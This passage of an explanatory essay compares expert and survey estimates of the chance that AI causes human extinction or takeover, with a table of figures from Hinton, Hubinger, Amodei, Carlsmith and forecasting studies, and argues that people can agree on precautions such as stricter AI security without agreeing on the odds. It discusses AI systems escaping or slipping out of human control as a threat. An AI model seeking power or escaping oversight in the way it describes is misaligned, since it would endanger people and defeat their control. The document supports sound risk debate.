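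The BBC's *Newsnight* then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, about Hubinger's number. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that the presenter asked whether there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent, but that nobody really knows how to estimate it. The question is ambiguous because "could", read literally, refers to whether AI will be able to kill everyone, which is more likely than AI doing so.

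In October Hinton told *The Guardian* that the chance of extinction "in the coming decades" was 10 to 20 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he meant to show the scale of the risk, not to make a precise prediction. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per decade, the total would be 19 per cent over two decades and about 37 per cent by 2070. Hinton's two statements are therefore consistent only if "the coming decades" means about two decades, or if he expects the risk to fall later.

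Other well-known estimates are vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". That outcome could include people using AI to make biological weapons, which would not be an AI takeover. Axios also suggests that researchers who say 10 per cent may just mean they are extremely uncertain.

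Surveys use more careful wording, but they still combine different outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of respondents, asked only about cases where these outcomes resulted from people being unable to control AI, gave a median answer of 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording.

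In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

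Each group has a weakness. Some of the specialists probably entered the field because they were already worried, and the superforecasters had earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years. Both groups also expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later, and it did so in 2025. That error is a reason to raise their estimates of AI's future abilities, but it is little evidence of whether AI will seek power or whether people will contain it.

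| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
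| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Extinction | "In the coming decades" | 10–20% |

A probability of extinction can't simply be used as a probability of takeover. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, a 10 per cent chance of extinction by takeover would imply a 20 per cent chance of takeover. Loss of control, which can be temporary, is even more likely than takeover.

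Some of the most serious warnings include no probability. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. This forecast is conditional, so to turn it into an overall probability, we would need to know how likely he thinks people are to build superintelligence without better alignment.

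In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of a superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that he opposed a "handover" of society to AI but strongly believed a good future was possible if the industry changed course. He gave no probability, so we can't say whether he is more or less worried than Hinton. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's own work.

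Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objects to Hinton's estimate. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He is right that Hinton hasn't measured the risk, but Huang hasn't measured it either, and he has said there is virtually no chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. Both claims could be true, because Huang's deadline is much earlier than Hinton's.

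### Agreeing on precautions without agreeing on the odds

Two people can differ tenfold on the chance of extinction from AI and still support the same precaution. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 0.5 per cent and a worried person at 5 per cent, and both think a precaution such as stricter security at AI companies would remove a fifth of the risk. With about eight billion people alive, the precaution would save 8 million lives on average by the sceptic's estimate and 80 million by the worried person's. Both should support it unless it is extraordinarily expensive.

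They would disagree about a long pause in AI development if it also removed a fifth of the risk but delayed medical advances that could have saved 20 million people. The worried person should support that pause and the sceptic should oppose it. The argument for precautions also no longer holds if the estimated risk is low enough. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion would expect even the stricter security to save fewer than two lives, and could reasonably decline to pay for it.

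A sceptic may have other reasons to want the same protection. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly challenges that argument. But Franzen also expects people to have equally powerful AI on their side, and he worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. He still sees great value in cooperation on AI security between companies and between countries. Better security would make it harder for criminals to steal a model and could make it harder for a model to escape.

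Hinton has gone further than Franzen, joining 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate an international agreement with China. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent could reject the pause and the ban as too costly but still want companies to report dangerous incidents and let outsiders investigate them.
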